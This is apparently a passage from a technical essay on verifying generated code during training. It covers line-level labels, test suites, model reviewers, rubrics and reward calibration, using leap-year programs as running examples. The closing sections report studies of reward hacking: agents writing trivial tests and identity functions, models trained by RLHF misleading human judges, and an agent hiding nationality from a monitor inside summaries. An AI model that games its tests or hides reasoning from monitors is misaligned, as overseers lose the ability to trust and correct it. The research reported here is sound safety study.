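The four original tests label every line of every program as correct. The reader objects to the last line of program B, which classifies all other years as ordinary, and to the only line of program C. Testing all 400 years produces exactly the same labels as the reader's. For program B, the search cuts the program after the second line, then the third, then the fourth, where it finds the fault.

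This agreement depends on the programs and on the question the reader asks. The longer version of program B lists all 97 leap years in the range, so the 400 tests would label every line "correct", but a reader would still object to it. A stricter reader might object to the first line of program B, because a sensible leap-year function has no reason to check for 1996. No set of correct tests would label that line "incorrect", since a model can always write the calendar rule below it.

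The only line of program C is the last line of program A. It is wrong in program C because the two lines that should come before it are missing. A label has to go on a line that exists, so the line that ends the function too early is labeled as wrong. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training models to write interactive web pages, points out that missing logic may leave no trace in the record of what ran. Its method therefore gives extra credit to code that ran during successful actions and does not identify the code responsible for failed ones.

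### Why passing programs get no useful labels

If a program passes all the tests, every beginning of it has at least one ending that passes, the one the model originally wrote. A thorough search would therefore label every line correct. Programs A, B, C and D all pass the four tests, so these labels give no reason to prefer one to another.

A search limited to 20 endings might miss the original ending and label a line of a passing program incorrect. That label would only show that the model had difficulty writing the rest of the program.

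In mathematics, line labels computed from the final answer would mark the false claim that "there are 2 days in a day" as correct, because the solution containing it still reached the right answer.

Some methods score a line by the fraction of endings that pass, rather than by whether any ending passes. Within a passing program, this score can vary from line to line, but it should be 1 after the last line because there is nothing left to write. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes such fractions as noisy and corrects them during training, using test results for finished programs. This correction makes the scores more consistent with the tests, so it can't fix errors in the tests themselves.

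A reward model trained on labels from many problems might still give program C a lower score, for example because tests for other problems failed programs with missing exceptions. The lower score would then come from those other tests or from what the model learned before this training, since the labels for program C mark no errors.

A reader's labels add information because the reader knows the specification, but they can also add mistakes. A reader who had forgotten the century rule would label the second line of program A as incorrect.

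Dai and colleagues want their labels to help a model learn from programs that fail, and don't claim that the labels find hidden faults. They consider it "improbable" that incorrect code passes all the tests, and so see less need to verify intermediate steps in programming than in mathematics. Ye and colleagues' experience with MBPP suggests that how improbable it is depends a good deal on the tests.

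### Finding where a program went wrong

A failed test usually doesn't show which part of the program the model should change. When training uses only the test result, it makes the model less likely to write any of the program, including the 99 good lines of a 100-line program with one mistake. The good lines may become more likely again when they appear in programs that pass, but this takes many attempts.

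*BoostAPR* (2026) makes this argument mathematically for models that repair programs. If only 20 of the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a patch are real edits, crediting exactly those 20 can reduce the variance of the training updates by a factor of five, so the model should need fewer examples to learn the same thing. A real labeler will choose the tokens less accurately, so the improvement will be smaller.

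Dai and colleagues trained two models on about 30,000 programming problems, first with test results alone and then with test results plus a reward model trained on their labels. The reward model scored each line and gave the training procedure a starting point for estimating how well an unfinished program was going. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, tests only | Qwen2.5-7B, with line labels | Doubao-Lite, tests only | Doubao-Lite, with line labels |
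|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 70.9 |
| MBPP | 62.4 | 65.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 29.8 |

The line labels helped in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.8 points. The benefit came from answers longer than about 100 tokens. On shorter answers, the effect was neutral or slightly negative. This is what one would expect if the labels help by locating mistakes, since a mistake in a one-line program like C can only be on that line.

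The choice of training data also supports this explanation. Dai and colleagues got their best result for Doubao-Lite on LiveCodeBench, 29.8%, by training the reward model only on programs whose labels change partway through, meaning those that failed but had a beginning the generating model could complete correctly. When they also used labels from programs that passed at once or had no such beginning, the score was 26.9%, lower than the 28.2% for tests alone.

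The model could also exploit the line scores by writing more lines to earn extra reward, so Dai and colleagues divided each score by the number of lines. It could still pad its programs with comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so they gave comments a neutral label. They also reduced the weight of the line scores to a tenth of its usual value once a program passed all its tests.

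Ye and colleagues' gains are harder to assess. They trained a small model (770 million parameters) and tested it on 100 MBPP problems, with their extra tests. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 18.0% before reinforcement learning and 18.7% after training on line labels. Models trained with four kinds of outcome reward solved between 18.1% and 20.1%, so the best of them beat the model trained on line labels. With 80 attempts, the model trained on line labels solved 63.8% and the best outcome-trained model solved 62.0%, a difference of about two problems. The advantage was larger on problems with long solutions, 59.6% compared with 53.4%. Ye and colleagues also caution that the reward models were trained on different data, which makes direct comparison difficult.

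A more recent method locates mistakes without a reward model for lines. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run a failing program and a correct one on the first input that the failing program gets wrong. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of values in the failing program's variables at point *k*, they look for the first point at which it differs from the correct program's:

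$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \neq S_k^{\text{ref}}\}$$

A second model helps match the two programs, and training then penalizes only the code at that point. This raised the success rate on HumanEval from 79.0% to 82.1%, or about five problems, and on MBPP from 67.4% to 68.9%, compared with spreading the penalty over the whole program. Most of the gain disappeared when Kumar and colleagues penalized a random place or a later point where the programs differed. The method doesn't single out any lines in programs that pass, so it can't penalize a fault that the tests miss.

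Kumar and colleagues' method uses some information from outside the tests. The second model extracts rules from the correct solution, such as which data structures a program may use, and programs that break them earn no reward. If the correct solution were program A, such rules could reject program D even though it passes every test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may exclude unusual correct programs, but say this appears to be rare.

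### Opinions about unfinished reasoning

*Reasoning Through Execution* reports that feedback on whole programs worked better than feedback on individual lines of reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model searched for solutions to 162 difficult problems by writing some reasoning and a program, getting feedback, and developing the most promising attempts. It solved 59.9% of the problems with feedback on finished, executed programs and 38.3% with a score for each line of reasoning. When specially trained models gave the scores, the figures were 37.0% for whole programs and 32.1% for lines.

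This need not contradict Dai and colleagues, because the lines in this experiment were written reasoning, and their scores were opinions rather than the results of completing programs from them and running the tests. The search that judged finished programs could use test results, and its success rate fell from 59.9% to 43.8% without them. Most of its advantage over the line scores therefore came from running the programs.

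Scoring models trained on better judgments didn't close the gap. One learned from 13,644 labels by GPT-4o, and another from 836 steps that three of the researchers had each spent 12 hours checking. The researchers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With 100 model calls per problem, the search that used test results solved 64.2%, compared with 35.8% and 42.0% for the two scoring models.

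In 2026, Zhang, Qin and colleagues compared reward models that, without access to tests, chose one of eight programs for each problem. On LiveCodeBench, a line-level model chose better than an outcome-level one for three of the five models that wrote the programs, and worse for the other two. Their own reward model, which scores whole functions, did best for all five. For o4-mini, the strongest of the five, its choices solved 80.9% of the 131 problems, compared with 79.4% for the outcome-level model, a difference of about two problems. The line-level model came from another team, so differences in training may matter as much as how much code a model scores at a time.

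Few step-level reward models for code are available for others to test. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) needed one and identified two, but neither had all three of public weights, a declared license and a demonstration that it could score the steps of a function.

### Adding tests for each function

Labels from additional tests can reveal a fault in a program that passes the original tests. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) have a model split a correct solution into functions and write tests for each one, keeping only tests that the correct solution passes. The model being trained then writes its own version of each function. The method swaps these versions into the correct solution one at a time and runs the tests for the replaced function.

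One program was supposed to calculate how many time slots a list of tasks needs. The answer cannot be smaller than the number of tasks, but one function did not enforce this limit. The program passed all the original tests, but the function failed its new tests. A test of the whole program with enough different tasks would probably have found the same fault, so finding it depended more on having a better test than on testing a smaller part of the program.

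Nechnech and colleagues' training results support the same conclusion. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 11.5% after training on outcomes alone and 12.8% with function labels added. When they left out cases where the function labels conflicted with the program's result, the score fell back to 11.5%. The remaining labels still showed which function was at fault in ordinary failing programs, but they gave no improvement on that benchmark and very little on LiveCodeBench. Nechnech and colleagues call this remaining signal "largely redundant" with the outcome.

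The gain of 1.3 points is about two of the benchmark's 148 problems, though it appeared in all three training runs. The result is also puzzling, because Kumar and colleagues saw a gain from location alone. One possible reason is that a function is a coarser target than the point where two runs first differ.

The labels located faults well. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions labeled incorrect with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labeled correct repaired 1.2%.

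The labels are no better than the tests they are computed from. In a problem about matching left and right shoes, the only test for one function used an empty list. Both functions in the program got the label "correct" even though the program was wrong.

Nechnech and colleagues also tried replacing the test results with labels from a model, GPT-5.4 mini. Its labels matched the test results for 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed, and training on the model's labels gave worse results. However, they had given the model each function with its tests and asked it to predict whether the function would pass. Running the tests already answers that question, so the experiment doesn't show what a reader could add by comparing the code with the specification.

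In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of label. They train models to write tests that expose bugs, and label each step of a model's reasoning by sampling eight continuations. Because these labels are "sensitive to the completion model", they have another model read the steps, and keep a piece of reasoning only if that model's judgments match every label. Feedback on separate steps then raised the success rate from 25.2% to 27.7%, a gain of about 11 tasks out of 437. But the filter discards any reasoning on which the two disagree. If somebody applied it to the leap-year programs with the original four tests, a reader's objection to program C would remove the program from the training data, and the reward model would never learn that program C's line was wrong.

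## Selecting and training models with tests, reviews or both

When tests and a reviewer disagree about a program, a developer can use both verdicts instead of discarding the program. One use is selection, in which an agent attempts the same task several times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the verifier makes a mistake during selection, the developer ends up with one bad program, but the same mistake during training makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

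### Choosing one patch out of many

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two verifiers on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt at each. With 26 attempts, it produced at least one correct patch for 64.4% of the tasks, which is the score a perfect verifier would have achieved by choosing among them.

The first verifier runs tests. A second agent studies the repository and writes new tests for the issue. The verifier rules out any patch that does worse than the others on the project's existing tests, then counts how many new tests each remaining patch passes.

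The other verifier is execution-free. A 14-billion-parameter model reads the issue, the agent's trajectory and the patch, and predicts YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded. Its score is the relative probability of YES:

$$s_{\text{reader}} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

Selecting by tests solved 43.7% of the tasks and selecting by the reader solved 42.8%, a difference of about five tasks. But the two verifiers made different kinds of errors.

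The tests often couldn't separate good patches from bad ones. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of them gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, so even the unrepaired code passed them, and many others contained errors, so the correct fix failed them. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning a wrong patch passed them and a correct one failed. A leap-year test that expects Excel's answer for 1900 would be toxic because program C would pass it and program A would fail.

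The reader's scores almost never tie, but they depended heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a reader on the patch alone, its selections solved only 37.6% of the tasks. They also found that when the reader wrongly accepted a patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, the two passages that received the most attention inside the network were the agent's own remarks, including "Great! The fix works". Jain and colleagues conclude that the reader relies on the agent's thoughts more than on the patch.

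The drop to 37.6% is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. It shows that the trajectory helped the reader choose correct patches, but a trajectory contains the output of commands and tests as well as the agent's opinions. A reader that uses this output is partly relying on execution.

To combine the verifiers, Jain and colleagues keep only the *n* patches that the reader likes best, and add the two scores:

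$$s(p) = \begin{cases} \text{new tests passed by } p + s_{\text{reader}}(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is in the reader's top } n \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test count is a whole number and the reader's score is at most 1, so the score mostly serves to break ties. Suppose the tests are the original four leap-year tests plus the toxic one for 1900. Program A passes four and program C passes five. If the reader scores them 0.9 and 0.2, the totals are 4.9 and 5.2, so the incorrect program ranks first. The reader can prevent this only by leaving program C out of its top *n*.

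The combination solved 51.0% of the tasks, at least seven points more than either verifier alone. Without the top-*n* rule it solved 49.8%, and with only the project's existing tests it solved 47.4%. Writing more tests was a better use of computing power than making more attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3%.

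### Criteria written for each task

A reader who sees only the issue and the patch may not know what the rest of the project expects. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository first and write a rubric, or checklist, for judging patches. The criteria cover whether a patch edits only what it needs to, does what the issue asks, avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and seems likely to run correctly. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch and gives each criterion a mark *s<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0, and the patch's score is

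$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for the leap-year function might require the century rule (weight 3), a calculation instead of a list of years (weight 3), and no changes to other functions (weight 1). Program A would score 1, program C 4/7 and program B 1/7. Program D should also score 1, but it will only if GPT-5 works out what the remainders after division by 25 and 16 do.

GPT-5 wasn't given the agent's trajectory, partly because of Jain and colleagues' finding about readers and agents' thoughts. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when each method chose one of 16 patches.

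| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5 reading the issue and patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 with Claude's rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Claude studied the repository before writing the tests and the reference patch, as it did for the rubric, so that step alone doesn't explain the rubric's advantage. Tests must run to provide any information, and every patch for a task scored zero if Claude failed to produce a usable test file. A reference patch can count against a correct fix that takes a different approach.

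The rubrics sometimes gave a low score to a patch that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections in such cases as substantive, for example that the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% mostly as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. But GPT-5 had also used the rubrics to mark the patches, so its classification isn't an independent check on them. The success rates in the table don't show whether the objections were valid either, because the benchmark counts any patch that passes the hidden tests as correct.

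### Choosing programs for a model to imitate

Developers also use verifiers to choose training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example programs, so someone has to decide which examples are good enough. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied how that decision affects the trained model. They had DeepSeek-V3 write the problems, candidate programs and tests, then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of the programs and a fixed set of other examples. They repeated the training with different rules for choosing the 70,000.

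DeepSeek-V3 wrote three kinds of test suite. For the minimal suites, it was given only the problem. For the structured suites, it was also given a candidate program and the minimal tests, and tried to cover what those tests had missed. For the contrastive suites, it was given several candidates and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail. The structured suites improved the trained model's success rate by three points over the minimal ones, and the contrastive suites improved it by one more point.

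Gureja and colleagues then replaced the tests with code review by a language model. For each problem, GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the candidate programs and picked one as correct, without running any of them. Models trained on these programs did about as well as those trained on programs selected with the structured tests, and better than those trained on programs selected with the minimal tests.

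The tests and the readers reached this result with largely different programs. The programs selected by the structured tests overlapped about 33% with those selected by each reader, while the two readers' selections overlapped 49%. One verifier may therefore keep useful examples that another discards.

The minimal tests discarded some good programs. When Gureja and colleagues ran tests written by junior programmers on 100 programs that had failed the minimal tests, 49 of the programs passed. Some of those 49 may still be wrong, since the programmers' tests could have gaps too. But agreement between the two sets of tests was barely better than chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

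Stricter testing could also make the training data worse. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by three points, but requiring three or four lowered its performance again. The additional tests removed more of the hard problems, and a separate experiment found that training on a mixture with more hard problems improved results by six points over one with more easy problems. Accepting programs that passed 60–80% of their tests worked better than requiring 100%, although with the minimal suites a similar relaxation slightly lowered performance.

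Given these results, Gureja and colleagues tested whether checking solutions still matters. They compared two solutions to each problem, a "correct" one and an "incorrect" one, which passed 85% and 5% of their tests on average. Training on the "correct" solutions gave results three points better. Both sets covered the same problems, so problem difficulty can't explain the difference.

The comparison between tests and readers has no such control. The readers may have kept a better mixture of problems rather than judged the programs more accurately. The scores for all the trained models also came from tests, so they would not have reflected a reader's preference for maintainable programs. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate chosen examples doesn't give it repeated chances to learn what the verifier will accept.

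### Rewards from tests and a reader

*SWE-RM* describes a reader built for reinforcement learning. Like Jain and colleagues' reader, it takes in the whole trajectory and computes a score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities of YES and NO. Its developers collected trajectories from Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models and labeled each by whether its patch passed the tests that had failed on the original code.

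The developers found that a reader that improves selection can still work badly as a training reward. Two early readers, A and B, improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the developers used them as rewards, the model trained with reader A improved smoothly, but training with reader B became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score. For example, an agent might make two correct attempts and two wrong ones, and training might subtract from each attempt's score the average of the other three, as Xu and colleagues do with test results.

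| Attempt | Reader's score | Score minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | +0.38 |
| Correct | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | +0.05 |

Selection works perfectly here, because the top attempt is correct. But training would discourage the second correct attempt and encourage both wrong ones.

*SWE-RM* therefore adds two measures. The first, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

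$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\bigl[s(\text{correct}) > s(\text{wrong})\bigr]$$

In the example it is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The second measure is calibration. If a reader is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts that it scores near 0.9 are correct. To measure the error, one sorts the *N* attempts into groups *B<sub>m</sub>* with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that are correct:

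$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share correct in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\,\bigr|$$

Reader A's AUC was 0.095 higher than reader B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Since reader B was worse on both measures, we can't tell which weakness caused the collapse. More training data improved calibration. A reader trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

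The final reader also worked well for selection, raising Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing from 32 attempts. Part of the improvement came from a longer context. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while one with a limit of 128,000 could score 99.5%.

For reinforcement learning, the developers added the reader's score to a reward from the tests:

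$$r = s_{\text{reader}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch passes} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A patch that passes the tests gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a finished patch that fails gets one between 0 and 1. The reader can't score a failing patch above a passing one, but it can score patches with the same test result differently, so the model can learn even when every attempt fails.

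Training with both tests and reviews reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. Training with reviews alone improved quickly at first but did less well later. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
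| Reader only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated reader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The reader alone did about as well as the tests alone, and both together did slightly better on all four. The poorly calibrated reader did much worse than either, so developers take a risk if they replace tests with a reader after checking only how well it selects.

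The good reader may have learned mostly to predict test results, because its training labels came from tests. A program like C is labeled correct if it passes the tests for its training task, and a good patch is labeled wrong if the tests reject it because a function has the wrong name, as in the pylint task. As with line labels computed from tests, the reader might still judge program C incorrect because of what it learned elsewhere, but the benchmarks can't show this because they use tests too.

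Neither GPT-5 with a rubric nor Gureja and colleagues' readers depend on such labels for their verdicts. Both miss some errors, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the tests.

### Gaming the reviewer

A model can also learn to game a reward based on code review. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, model reviewers missed much of the cheating on repository tasks, even though nobody had trained the agents to evade them.

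Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training rewards the model for what they approve of. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for difficult problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write tests.

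After the model was trained, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

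However, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each programming problem, rather than for convincing people. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people judging a program usually wrote two or three simple tests. It agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people). The experiment is therefore also an example of training on weak tests. When they trained a model on the full test suites instead, its programs became more correct, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

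The wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, even though those tests were never used in training. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to follow and left the students more dependent on testing. A reviewer who sends back anything that isn't obviously correct, as ezyang does, might have rejected many of them.

Wen and colleagues did use human judgments for the reward in a second task, answering questions about long passages. They trained reward models to imitate those judgments, then used the reward models to train the answering model. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. This is more direct evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but it concerns written arguments, not source code.

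Later work has mostly studied models that read other models' output. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that an agent can learn to hide its intentions from a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues found another example using invented loan applications. An agent summarized each application, then decided whether to approve the loan using only its summary. A monitor read the summary and penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

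The agent learned to score almost perfectly, which required using nationality, but the monitor rarely flagged anything. The agent had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and got much the same result, so the penalty probably didn't teach the agent to hide its use of nationality. The reward for the later decision was enough to make it hide a signal in a summary that looked fine.

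### Approving each step

MONA, a training method from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, withholds that later reward from earlier steps. They also tested it on programming. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads a problem and writes ten tests. A second copy of the model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem well. The agent then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length.

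Let *q* be the score for the tests and *c* the reward for the program. The score for the tests has a weight of 0.1, so the credit for writing them is

$$\text{ordinary training: } 0.1\,q + \gamma c \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } 0.1\,q$$

Under ordinary training, the agent gains from writing tests that are easy to pass, but under MONA it doesn't. Everything else is the same, including the reviewer and the rewards it gives.

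The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and evaluated them on another 500. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote reasonable programs, but the ordinary agents' tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, one ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

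By about 500 steps, the ordinary agents were clearly cheating. Asked to sort a list, one wrote the same test ten times, with [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] as both the input and the expected output. Its program was

```
def test_function(A):
    return A
```

The MONA agent wrote `sorted(A)`. Both this program and the dishonest one pass the ten tests, but the dishonest one is eight characters shorter, so at 0.002 per character its length penalty is 0.016 lower. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

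The ordinary agents ended with higher scores on their own tests and lower scores on held-out ones. Farquhar and colleagues plot both scores over training but don't state final percentages. MONA didn't require the reviewer to notice that the tests were too easy or to have more information. It also didn't reward good coverage, so it probably worked because the model already tended to write varied tests and training no longer gave it an incentive to stop.

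The setup is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for training to improve it. Without this instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, but the MONA agents learned nothing new.

MONA also restricts the kind of review a trainer can use. The reviewer has to approve a step based on how useful it looks in advance, not on the result of running the rest of the task. When the researchers based the approval of loan summaries on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the agent started encoding nationality again. Line labels that developers compute by finishing a program and testing it would break this rule. A reader like the one in *SWE-RM* is a less clear case, because it judges a new trajectory without seeing the test result but learned to do so from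 earlier results.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent will usually get less of the measured reward, since it doesn't try to maximize the total. It also has no incentive to learn a good strategy whose value the reviewer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a strategy to a Go move by AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would first try better monitoring.

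A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked whether MONA would just teach agents to take actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing. One of the researchers replied that a judge may approve a wrong click when an agent is booking a restaurant table, but can then approve going back, so the agent should be inefficient rather than useless. That seems reasonable for accidental mistakes, but it is less reassuring if the agent has learned what the judge overlooks. Farquhar and colleagues agree that agents trained with MONA still have an incentive to make a single step look as good as possible.

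An agent that writes programs can game the tests in a single step. The agent in the coding experiment sometimes wrote a long chain of `if` statements containing the expected answer to each test, much like program B. MONA can't prevent this, because the agent writes the program and earns the reward for it in the same step. In that experiment, the length penalty kept the trick from increasing the agent's overall reward. But for leap years, the same penalty would favor program B, because it is shorter than program A.
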